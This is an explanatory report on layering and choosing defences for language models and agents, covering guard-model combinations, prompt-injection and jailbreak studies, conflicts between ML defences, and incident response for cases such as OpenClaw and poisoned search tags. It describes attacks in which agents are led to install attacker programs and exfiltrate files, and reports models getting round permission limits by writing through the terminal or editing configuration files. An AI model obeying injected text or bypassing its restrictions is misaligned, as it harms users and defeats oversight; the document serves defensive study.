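The procedure produced three recommendations. In the table, OSS is a guard model with 20 billion parameters, and SR changes the prompt and needs no extra model.

| Priority | Defences | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Parameters in guard models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | PromptGuard and OSS on the prompt; SR; LlamaGuard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the answer | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
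| Answer quality | PromptGuard and OSS on the prompt; LlamaGuard and WildGuard on the answer | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory | PromptGuard and WildGuard on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

The results carried over well to two newer models and to a mostly new set of harmful requests. The security combination reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations wrongly rejected 7% to 8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 1.2% for the low-memory pair.

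The results for separate stages show that the choice of an additional defence matters, and that a guard's solo score can be a poor guide to what it will add. LlamaGuard and WildGuard, both screening answers, left 16.3% of the original attack success. GuardReasoner cut attack success by 67.2% on its own, but adding it as a third guard on the answers only lowered the remainder to 13.3%, so it stopped less than a fifth of what the other two had missed. Putting PromptGuard and OSS in front of the two answer guards instead lowered the remainder to 5.4% and reduced answer quality less. The comparison is rough, because this option adds two guards instead of one and all these figures are averages over five attacks.

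CASCADE might also discard a useful defence, because it chooses the best options within each stage before combining stages. Luo and Han acknowledge that two options which look poor separately may work well together. In a small example from Yang's results, a list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught nine that three models had let through.

The evidence for these combinations is roughly grade 2. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and nobody then designed an attack against the chosen combinations. They tested only single prompts from a malicious user, so the results don't show how well the combinations work in long conversations or against text planted where an agent will read it.

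### Where an attack on an agent stops

When an attack on an agent fails, the model may have refused, or the software around it may have blocked the action. A plain attack success rate does not distinguish the two, so a team cannot tell which part to strengthen. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separated them in October by recording everything that passed between the agent's software and its model. (This is Yuelin Han, not the co-author of CASCADE.)

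In the experiment, an attacker used A2A, a protocol through which agents send each other tasks, to persuade the target agent to install a small program. The program then received commands directly from the attacker and sent back stolen files without involving the agent again. Han tried three versions of the attack on 15 pairings of agent software and model, 20 times each.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
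|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped of its own accord | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model complied fully in 325 runs, and the software blocked only 82 of those, or about a quarter, because the model found ways around the restrictions. When one agent's file-writing tool refused to write outside a permitted folder, the model wrote the file through the terminal. When another agent's list of permitted commands stopped an action, the model edited the configuration file directly. Restrictions on actions therefore need to cover every route to the same result, so a roadmap entry that says "restrict file writes" should also name the terminal.

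The agent software also affected how often the model refused. Hermes, which precedes messages from other agents with a warning that the sender is untrusted, had the lowest attack success at 12%. OpenClaw, which labels them only as coming over A2A, had 24%, and Claude Code, which added no label, had 45%. To test the warning, Han chose a pairing in which hermes had stopped every attack, then replaced the warning with neutral wording. Attack success rose from zero to 60%. Adding a similar warning to tool descriptions reduced attack success from 95% to zero.

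Adding a warning label takes almost no effort, so it is a promising candidate, but the evidence is thin. Han picked the pairing where the label seemed to matter most, and zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The attacker also didn't try to overcome the label. Nasr and colleagues did try to overcome two defences based on prompt wording, and succeeded more than 95% of the time. Han also tuned the attack to produce a spread of outcomes, so the shares in the table are not estimates of real-world risk.

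### Defences that undo each other

Two defences conflict when using both makes at least one of them much less effective. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to look for such conflicts. One they found is between watermarking and differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data. An owner can watermark a model by training it to give particular answers on a small set of unusual images, so that they can later prove someone has stolen it. A suspect model that gives the same answers is probably a copy.

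The watermark works only if the model memorises those unusual images, and private training limits what the model can learn from any single example. Each example normally changes the model by an amount and in a direction given by its gradient g. The usual private method, DPSGD, first shortens any gradient longer than a limit c,

g′ = g · min(1, c / ‖g‖)

and then adds random noise. Ordinary images survive this because many similar ones push the model in the same direction. A watermark image has few others to support it, and its gradient is long because the model finds it hard to fit. If c is 1 and the gradient has length 20, the image loses 95% of its influence.

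On handwritten digits, the model gave the watermark answers 97% of the time after normal training and 36% after private training. On CIFAR-10, the figure fell from 97% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Private training also cut the CIFAR-10 model's ordinary accuracy from 92% to 38%, so that model was hardly worth stealing, but the digit model was still 97% accurate. Szyller and Asokan could restore the digit watermark by leaving the watermark images out of the private part of the training, but they question whether the resulting model still has its privacy guarantee.

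A conflict between defences can also weaken one that nobody is checking. In a test that combined the same watermark with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the watermark survived, but the model's accuracy on adversarial images fell from 82% to 65%.

A defence against one attack may also make a different attack easier. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys these effects and suggests that most come from changes in how far a model overfits or memorises its training data. Adversarial training, for example, makes membership inference easier, so a hospital that used it to protect an image classifier from evasion might expose which patients were in the training set. According to *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing these interactions, there is still no comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind them.

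### Predicting conflicts before testing

Testing every pair of defences is expensive, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, developed a short flowchart called Def\Con. It takes two defences, the first applied before the second:

1. If both act at the same stage (before, during or after training), predict a conflict only when the second changes the whole model or all of the training data, because it may overwrite the first.
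2. If they act at different stages, check whether the first relies on something that is normally a weakness. Backdoor watermarks do, because they are backdoors. If it does not, predict no conflict.
3. If it does, predict a conflict when the second defence protects against that weakness.

This rule correctly predicts that removing backdoors from a model will also remove its watermark. Under the simpler rule it replaces, defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages, so backdoor removal and watermarking would count as compatible.

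Def\Con was right about seven of eight combinations from earlier research, but this is a weak test because its designers had refined it on earlier work. They then trained models with 30 new combinations, and Def\Con was right about 27. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs, was 81%. This rose to 86% when adjusting the settings of one pair removed the conflict. The simpler rule had a balanced accuracy of 36%.

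In the new test, Def\Con correctly classified all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicting pairs. All three errors were dangerous because they labelled conflicting defences as compatible. One missed conflict matters a great deal for a roadmap that covers both evasion and backdoors. Combining adversarial training with pruning reduced accuracy on adversarial images from 77% to 46% on pictures of clothing, and from 37% to zero on faces. Trying other settings did not help. Duddu and colleagues suspect that pruning removes parameters the model needs to resist evasion.

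If the flowchart predicts that two defences will conflict, that is a good reason to look for another pair, but a pair it predicts to be compatible still needs testing. The experiments covered small image classifiers and left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Nobody has shown that the flowchart works for language models or agents.

### What the defences cost in completed work

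A defence can also conflict with the agent's job. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in their paper on the *AgentDyn* benchmark that this problem went unnoticed in earlier tests because the tasks were too predictable. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. A defence can therefore appear to stop attacks there without hindering the agent, simply by holding it to its first plan and making it ignore every instruction it encounters. But on a real website, the agent may have to follow an instruction such as "please log in first".

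AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The researchers combined the tasks with malicious instructions to make 560 test cases. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
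|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign (trained to resist injection) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter (removes tools that seem unnecessary) | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
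| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent using it also failed every task. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent has seen anything, which cannot work when the next step depends on what a web page contains. ProtectAI and PIGuard treated helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard2 seemed harmless when there was no attack, but when there was one, it deleted the whole text containing the malicious instruction, including the parts the agent needed.

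DRIFT is the most useful of the strict defences in this test, although it loses nearly half of the completed tasks. Meta SecAlign keeps far more of them, but its security benefit is hard to judge. Its base model had an attack success rate of 11.9%, only slightly higher than Meta SecAlign's, but completed just 10% of the users' tasks and may have failed at the attackers' tasks for the same reason.

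These tasks are close to a worst case for defences that plan ahead. CaMeL's good results on AgentDojo are a better guide for a company whose agent pays invoices by the same three steps every day. The attack was also fixed and fairly weak, so the last column is probably too optimistic for every defence that lets the agent work.

### What false alarms cost

As attacks become rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms is false. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones in a million requests. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours.

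A second detector with the same accuracy can help or make things worse, depending on how the team combines them.

| When the system raises an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector flags the request | 95 | 9,999 |
| Either of two independent detectors flags it | About 100 | 19,898 |
| Both flag it, if their errors are independent | About 90 | 100 |
| Both flag it, if their errors have a correlation of 0.43 | About 92 | About 4,360 |

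Requiring detectors to agree reduces false alarms very well if the detectors make unrelated mistakes. If their false alarms are as correlated as the results from Yang's two models, it removes only a little over half of them, though the correlation may be different for false alarms. A team should therefore measure how much the detectors' mistakes overlap on harmless requests as well as on attacks.

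The harm from false alarms also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Most services would find it unacceptable to block 9,999 legitimate requests, but they might tolerate running those requests in a sandbox or asking the users to confirm an unusual payment.

### A rule for choosing

A team can build its set one defence at a time, asking what each candidate would add to those already chosen. Let R_a(S) be the share of attacks of type a that get past the set S, and w_a the harm that type would be expected to do with no defences. The value of adding defence d is

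G(d, S) = Σ_a w_a [R_a(S) − R_a(S ∪ {d})]

The sum covers every attack in the threat model, and the team applies it as follows:

1. Set aside any candidate that conflicts with the set. Use Def\Con's questions for a first check where they apply, then measure every affected defence, including those already in place.
2. Give no credit in the sum for links of grade 0 or 1. Such a defence may still be worth adding if it costs almost nothing.
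3. Where nobody has tested the defences together, assume the combination is only as good as its best member. If S lets through 10% of an attack and d lets through 20%, d gets no credit for that attack yet. To earn some, run the attacks that got past S against d. If d stops half of them, it reduces the share from 10% to 5%.
4. Add the candidate whose value most exceeds its cost in lost work, false alarms, delay and money. Stop when no candidate is worth its cost.
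5. If two candidates are close, choose the one that is easier to undo. A team can switch off a filter in minutes, but it can reverse pruning only if it kept the original weights, and removing differential privacy means training the model again.

The third step deliberately favours a defence that covers a new attack, or a later step of the same attack, over another version of a defence the team already has. Chu's recipes can provide sets to start from, but those sets need the same test.

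Consider an agent like Cline's, which sorts problem reports that anyone can submit.

| Candidate | What it covers | Evidence | Conflict with the agent's job | Cost | Ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's cache away from publishing jobs | The route to the credentials, whatever the text contains | Can reach grade 4 with a harmless test file | None | Slower builds | Easy |
| Label reports as untrusted | The model's decision to obey | Grade 1 | None known | Almost none | Easy |
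| DRIFT | Actions outside the user's task | Grade 3; 6.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded on one model | Small if sorting follows fixed steps | Unknown for this job; nearly half of completed tasks in AgentDyn | Easy |
| PIGuard | Instructions in the report's text | Grade 3; 28% to 71% of adaptive attacks succeeded | Serious, because bug reports often contain commands | Many rejected reports | Easy |

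The team should add the separate cache first, because it blocks the most damaging step and they can test it directly. They should not count on the label for any protection, but it is easy enough to add anyway. DRIFT is worth trying on a few hundred old reports to see how much sorting the agent still completes. The team should leave out PIGuard unless a similar trial shows that it can tell a bug report's commands from an attacker's. Someone who knows the whole design should then attack the assembled system.

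## Using a roadmap during an incident

A team choosing its defences in advance can spend days testing each one, but during an attack it may have only an hour and not yet know what the attack is. The order in which it acts is therefore very important. The table gives a sensible order and applies it to the WiFi attack, in which a false policy in an agent's memory sends staff to the attacker's web address.

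| Step | In the WiFi incident |
|---|---|
| 1. Contain the harm with measures that are easy to reverse | Switch off the agent's memory and document search; block the address on the company network |
| 2. Preserve the evidence | Copy the memory, the documents and the session logs |
| 3. Write a provisional description | Integrity attack that persists across sessions; entry point unknown (a document or a user) |
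| 4. Look up candidate defences | Rows for memory poisoning |
| 5. Deploy the fastest adequate one | Delete the false entry; reject new memories that contain an outside web address |
| 6. Test it against the observed attack and variants | Replay the document on a copy of the system, then reword it, then replace the web address with a phone number |
| 7. Replace it with a lasting repair | Record the source of every entry; have a person approve anything the agent saves as policy |

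The phone number in step 6 gets past the rule from step 5. The rule was still worth deploying because it stops the attack in progress, but the test shows that the team can't rely on it for long. A fast defence is adequate if it stops what the attacker is doing now and disrupts the company less than leaving the memory off. If staff can easily manage without the memory, the team can skip step 5 and keep the memory off until the lasting repair is ready. If the evidence still fits two attacks at step 5, a broad defence is often better, and the team can wait until step 7 to apply the full rule for choosing a set of defences.

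The first two steps can conflict, since resetting an agent's memory contains the attack but also destroys the best evidence of it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment. That is good advice if copying is quick, but not if the agent is sending out customer files in the meantime. A team can usually avoid the choice by starting with measures that don't alter stored data, such as disabling a tool or cutting off network access, and resetting the memory once it has been copied.

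Repairing the agent does not protect staff who have already given the attacker their passwords. The team has to reset those passwords, as after any phishing attack, and then check that the old ones no longer work. When Cline's developers replaced their publishing token, they did not check that the old one had stopped working.

### What to prepare beforehand

A team can use some of a roadmap's defences during an incident only if it has prepared them beforehand. For example, disabling an agent's tools requires someone with the authority to do it at any hour. Cline's developers took more than a month to decide to remove their agent, then removed it quickly.

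The Coalition for Secure AI provides a sample chart of responsibilities in which an AI engineer takes a model offline, an incident commander answers for the decision, and the legal team advises. This arrangement is reasonable for shutting down an entire customer-facing service, but too slow for pausing one tool. A team could let the engineer on call disable tools immediately and require consultation only for a full shutdown.

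A team can roll back to a clean version only if it has kept one. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) recommends rollback procedures and signed baselines, which are stored copies with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. For an agent, the copy should include the memory, document index and configuration as well as the model's weights.

The team should also keep copies of the system's memory from different dates. If an attacker planted a false memory three weeks ago, restoring last week's copy brings it back, while restoring last month's loses a month of legitimate memories. If the team has recorded where each entry came from, it can delete only the bad ones.

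Emergency filters need testing before an incident because an untested one can do more damage than the attack. In the AgentDyn tests, for example, PIGuard stopped the agent from completing most of its ordinary tasks. A team can keep a strict filter switched off and measure how many legitimate requests it would block. The roadmap should record who may switch on each emergency defence, how long that takes and when the team last rehearsed it.

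### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw shows how much a published roadmap can offer when the attacks are only days old. OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker later installed on users' machines, can act across a person's files and accounts without continuous supervision. Security researchers reported four ways to attack it within ten days:

- **25 January 2026.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, read the credentials for connected services in a configuration file, and got the agent to run commands with full privileges inside its container.
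- **26 January.** Researchers put hidden instructions in a "skill", an add-on for the agent, and shared it on a public registry. They also exploited weaknesses in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
- **1 February.** A researcher demonstrated a web link that, after one click, could change the agent's settings, escape its sandbox and run commands on the user's machine.
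- **3 February.** Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a web page whose hidden text made the agent run a program. The program then added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, through which an attacker could keep sending it commands.

MITRE (2026) published its report on 9 February, six days after the last of these. It lists 14 attack techniques across the four incidents and says that the investigation found seven new ones. MITRE rates all 14 as at least Demonstrated and gives the higher rating, Realized, to software supply chain compromise and to stealing data through an agent's tools. The four incidents were researchers' findings or demonstrations, so they are not evidence of how often criminals attacked OpenClaw.

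Eleven of the techniques have linked mitigations. Counting the links shows which ones recur.

| Mitigation | Linked techniques |
|---|---|
| Guardrails on what the model reads and writes | 6 |
| Restricting tool calls when the agent is handling untrusted data | 5 |
| Limiting the permissions of the agent's tools | 4 |
| Limiting the permissions of privileged agents | 4 |
| Limiting the permissions of single-user agents | 4 |
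| Human approval of the agent's actions | 3 |
| Memory hardening; separating the agent's components; logging; access controls on stored models | 1 each |
| "Still under investigation" | 3 |

The counts show how many techniques each mitigation might apply to, not how well it works. Guardrails rank first, but filters of this kind have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. The permission settings apply to fewer techniques, but they limit the harm even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

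The three techniques still under investigation are getting a user to open a malicious link, changing the agent's configuration, and escaping from the sandbox to the host machine. Together they make up most of the attack of 1 February, so a defender who looked up that attack step by step would have found little help. According to *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), the MITRE team wanted to find "chokepoint" techniques, the ones attackers rely on. Changing the configuration is one such chokepoint and among the techniques the team saw most often, but there was no defence to look up for it that day.

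A defender could still have done a lot on 9 February, relying more on the descriptions of the incidents than on the list of mitigations. Based on the first incident, they could have checked whether the control page was reachable from the internet and, if it was, closed it off and replaced every credential in the configuration file. The listed mitigations don't include these steps. The report identifies the flaw behind the one-click attack as CVE-2026-25253 but names no fixed version, so a defender would have had to look for an update from OpenClaw's developers. That same day, a user could also have followed the mitigations by removing permissions the agent did not need and requiring approval before it deleted files, used credentials or sent data out.

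Restricting tool calls on untrusted data would have been much harder. MITRE explains that OpenClaw stores text from web pages, commands from the user and output from skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each one. A rule therefore can't single out untrusted memories. The defender could have switched off the memory, or divided the work between an agent that reads outside material and another that holds the credentials. The most reliable option, which is missing from the list, was for anyone who didn't need OpenClaw to stop running it until its developers had fixed the problems.

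### A playbook for poisoned search results

MITRE's report lists measures but, unlike a playbook, does not put them in order. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, published a framework on 27 October 2025 that adapts NIST's general guidance on security incidents to AI systems. The framework's most useful idea is that the first containment measure should depend on how the system is built.

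| System | Early containment measures |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | Check inputs; filter content; make outputs less random |
| Language model with memory | Isolate sessions; reset the memory |
| Language model that searches documents | Quarantine the data source; check what the search returns |
| Agent with tools | Disable tools; require stricter authorisation |

The framework also contains six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that lets software carry out some of the steps. One covers Poison-RAG, an attack on systems that search a catalogue and pass the results to a language model, which then recommends products. The attacker changes only the tags attached to a product. The playbook has six main steps:

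1. A detector examines each new tag for an unexpected meaning or a large effect on how often products appear.
2. If a tag looks suspicious, the system temporarily removes the product from the search index.
3. The system alerts the staff who maintain the tags.
4. They correct, delete or approve the tags.
5. The system recalculates the product's embedding, the list of numbers that the search uses to compare items, and refreshes the index.
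6. The team logs the incident and marks it for long-term monitoring.

The fifth step is easy to forget. The search engine calculated the embedding from the poisoned tags, so correcting only the tags leaves the old embedding in place, and the search results may not change.

The second step is a mistake for some versions of the attack. According to the framework's case study, attackers find it easier to hide popular products than to promote obscure ones. If a seller has added tags that push a rival's product down the results, removing that product from the index hides it completely, which is what the attacker wanted. Restoring the previous day's tags would be better, while removal suits a product that the attacker is promoting. The right containment depends on the attacker's goal, but the playbook has no branch for it.

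The playbook also leaves out copying the state of the database before containment and trying to reproduce the attack after the repair, both of which the framework recommends elsewhere. Someone who followed only the playbook would overwrite the index and might then be unable to show what customers had seen. A team should copy the tags and the index before step 2. After step 5, it should repeat the affected searches and try other tags with a similar meaning. The playbook also starts from new tags, so it does not cover poison that predates the detector or a customer's complaint about strange recommendations.

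The prompt-injection playbook makes better use of an attack description because its response depends on how the malicious text entered the system. If a user typed the text, the team suspends that session. If it came from a web page, the team removes the page from the material the model reads or ranks it lower. If it is in the agent's configuration, the team disables the agent.

A responder moving from this framework to ATLAS should search by technique name. The framework's case studies give prompt injection the code AT1070, whereas ATLAS uses AML.T0051, and two of the case studies use AT1081 for different techniques.

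OWASP published its guide three months earlier and organised it by whether the attack hit the company's own AI system, its supply chain or an outside provider of models. This makes it the better starting point for a company that buys its models. If a model used through an API may be compromised, the guide recommends cutting the connection, disabling the code that calls the model and replacing the associated secrets. For recovery, the company can retire the model, return to a known good version, retrain it on verified data or confine it to limited uses, filtering its output in the meantime. The guide also recommends getting written confirmation from the vendor that the problem is fixed, then checking the new version independently.

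Its main weakness is that many of its lists don't help a responder choose. For example, it suggests adversarial training, robust optimisation or differential privacy when an attacker may have influenced a model, but doesn't explain which suits which attack. It also recommends Neural Cleanse for finding backdoors without mentioning that backdoors with several targets can evade this method. Both guides offer expert advice, so a team should treat their sequences of steps as untested until it has rehearsed them on its own system.

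### Learning from a single jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced what appears to be the first benchmark for how well a defender can adapt after a jailbreak. They argue that developers have not managed to build a model that resists every jailbreak, so a defender should also prepare to notice new ones and block them quickly.

The benchmark has six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a harmful request or leading the model towards it over several turns. The defender sees a few successful examples of each strategy and updates the defence. The researchers then test the defence on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions. For example, if the defender has seen requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, the altered version uses Morse code.

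All the defences start with "proliferation", in which a language model writes many variations on the observed jailbreak for different harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 variations for each strategy and compared five ways of using them.

| Method | How it uses the examples | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier that screens prompts | Best against both the same and altered attacks |
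| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns to block | Strong against the same attacks, much weaker against altered ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts | Also lost much of its effect against altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the screening model the five most similar known examples | Lost less of its effect against altered attacks |
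| Defence prompt | Adds protective text to the user's prompt | Gained little from extra variations |

With one observed example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning reduced attack success by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and 93.6% for altered ones. These figures are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the researchers trained the guard only on the original examples and about 1.3% when they added all the variations of those examples.

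Fine-tuning the guard hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. That result may be a little optimistic, because the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard probably adapted to it. The regex results are also a reason to test a new filter on variants of the attack during an incident, because a team that tested only on attacks like the one it had seen would have thought regex nearly as good as retraining.

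The researchers wrote the altered attacks in advance, so nobody tried to defeat the updated guard. This is grade 2 evidence on the scale for grading links. The benchmark also assumes that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to block the answer.

### How developers patch their models

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how a company that runs its own models used a similar method. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It divided by date about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier version. Training on variations of the earlier prompts reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%.

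Splitting the prompts by date is more realistic than splitting them at random, because a defender can learn only from past attacks. But the people who wrote the later prompts were still attacking the old classifier, so this too was a test against fixed attacks.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. It also blocked more harmless material. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If a company keeps adding emergency classifiers and never removes any, false positives may accumulate, which is one reason to replace each one once a lasting fix is ready.

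A much more public incident followed Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke the model within days and obtained information useful for cyberattacks, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a US think tank. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

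Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. It added that the demonstration involved only routine defensive work and that several other models, including some of its older ones, could produce the same demonstration. According to The Decoder, the new classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

Users therefore lost the model for 19 days while the severity of the jailbreak was in dispute. CNAS proposes judging severity by how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can reproduce it. The response could then range from a patch, to limiting access to users with a verified identity, to a complete shutdown. If Anthropic's account is right, a patch would have been enough. The government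 had no agreed way to check this at the time, so a company that prepares emergency measures should also prepare a way to reproduce and measure a reported attack.

### Attacks that nobody has noticed

A defender can patch only the attacks that somebody has found, and a simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker uses a new jailbreak at a steady rate for T days. The defender notices it after D days, takes another P days to deploy a patch, and the patch stops a share e of further attempts. The share of all attempts that the defender stops is

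e × (T − D − P) / T

If T is 30 days and e is 95%, the results are as follows.

| Day of detection | Time to patch | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 82% |
| 10 | 3 days | 54% |
| 20 | 3 days | 22% |
| 20 | 3 hours | 31% |
| Never | Any | 0% |

For a jailbreak that goes unnoticed until day 20, cutting the time to patch from three days to three hours raises the share stopped by about 9 percentage points. Noticing the jailbreak ten days sooner raises it by about 32 points. Companies report how fast they can retrain a classifier, but how soon they notice the attack matters more in cases like this.

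Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make the kind of weapon it worries about most, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days would be of limited use. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, monitors forums and black markets, and runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is a forecast, not a measurement, and it excludes jailbreaks that their discoverers keep secret.

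Research on real jailbreaks supports continually updating defences, within limits. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then retrained a detector every week, using its own verdicts to label the new data. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3% and worked as well as having people label everything.

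Weekly retraining works because most new jailbreaks resemble older ones, so the detector recognises enough of them to keep up. It fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels the attack as harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. A detector that learns from live traffic is also a natural target for a boiling-frog attack. Piet and colleagues did not test this, since they assumed attackers would not adapt to the detector.

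To find completely new attacks, the researchers developed a second method, based on what a suspicious prompt does rather than how it is worded. It separates the possible jailbreak from the harmful request and attaches the jailbreak to other requests that a model should refuse. If the model answers those too, the text is probably a jailbreak. When both methods wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, this one missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it caught some attacks that the detector missed, including computer-generated strings of odd characters. They suggest using it to alert human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms for its results to be used to retrain a detector automatically.

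A developer can also look for attacks before anyone uses them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas (unrelated to MITRE ATLAS), its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections and improve them by testing them on a simulated copy of the agent. Unlike outsiders, this model can read the agent's private reasoning. In one example, it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the updated version to all users.

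This answers part of the objection well, because the company can patch a flaw before the first real attack. OpenAI also reports that its attacking model found strategies missing from both its human tests and outside reports. But it gives no figures for how much the update reduced attack success, and expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. An automated attacker will also miss some attacks that people would find, as happened in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

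A stronger permanent defence may not remove the need for patching. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) presented an improved version of Anthropic's classifiers in January. CNAS reports that more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different requests. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute published a method that turns a filter's yes-or-no decisions into a score, which an automated search can gradually improve. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Because that was a different company's model, the result doesn't show that Anthropic's January system had failed, but it does show how quickly a new attack method can make earlier tests out of date. The institute's February method also requires large batches of harmful prompts, so watching for accounts that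 send them is a reasonable candidate defence.

Continual patching therefore suits attacks that an attacker must repeat many times to do serious harm. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate where a single harmful output can do great damage. An agent that can publish software poses a similar risk. Cline's altered program reached thousands of machines within hours, whereas even Anthropic's fastest process could have taken days to reach users. The separate cache and the limits on such an agent's permissions have to be in place before the attack, and they work even if nobody has noticed it.
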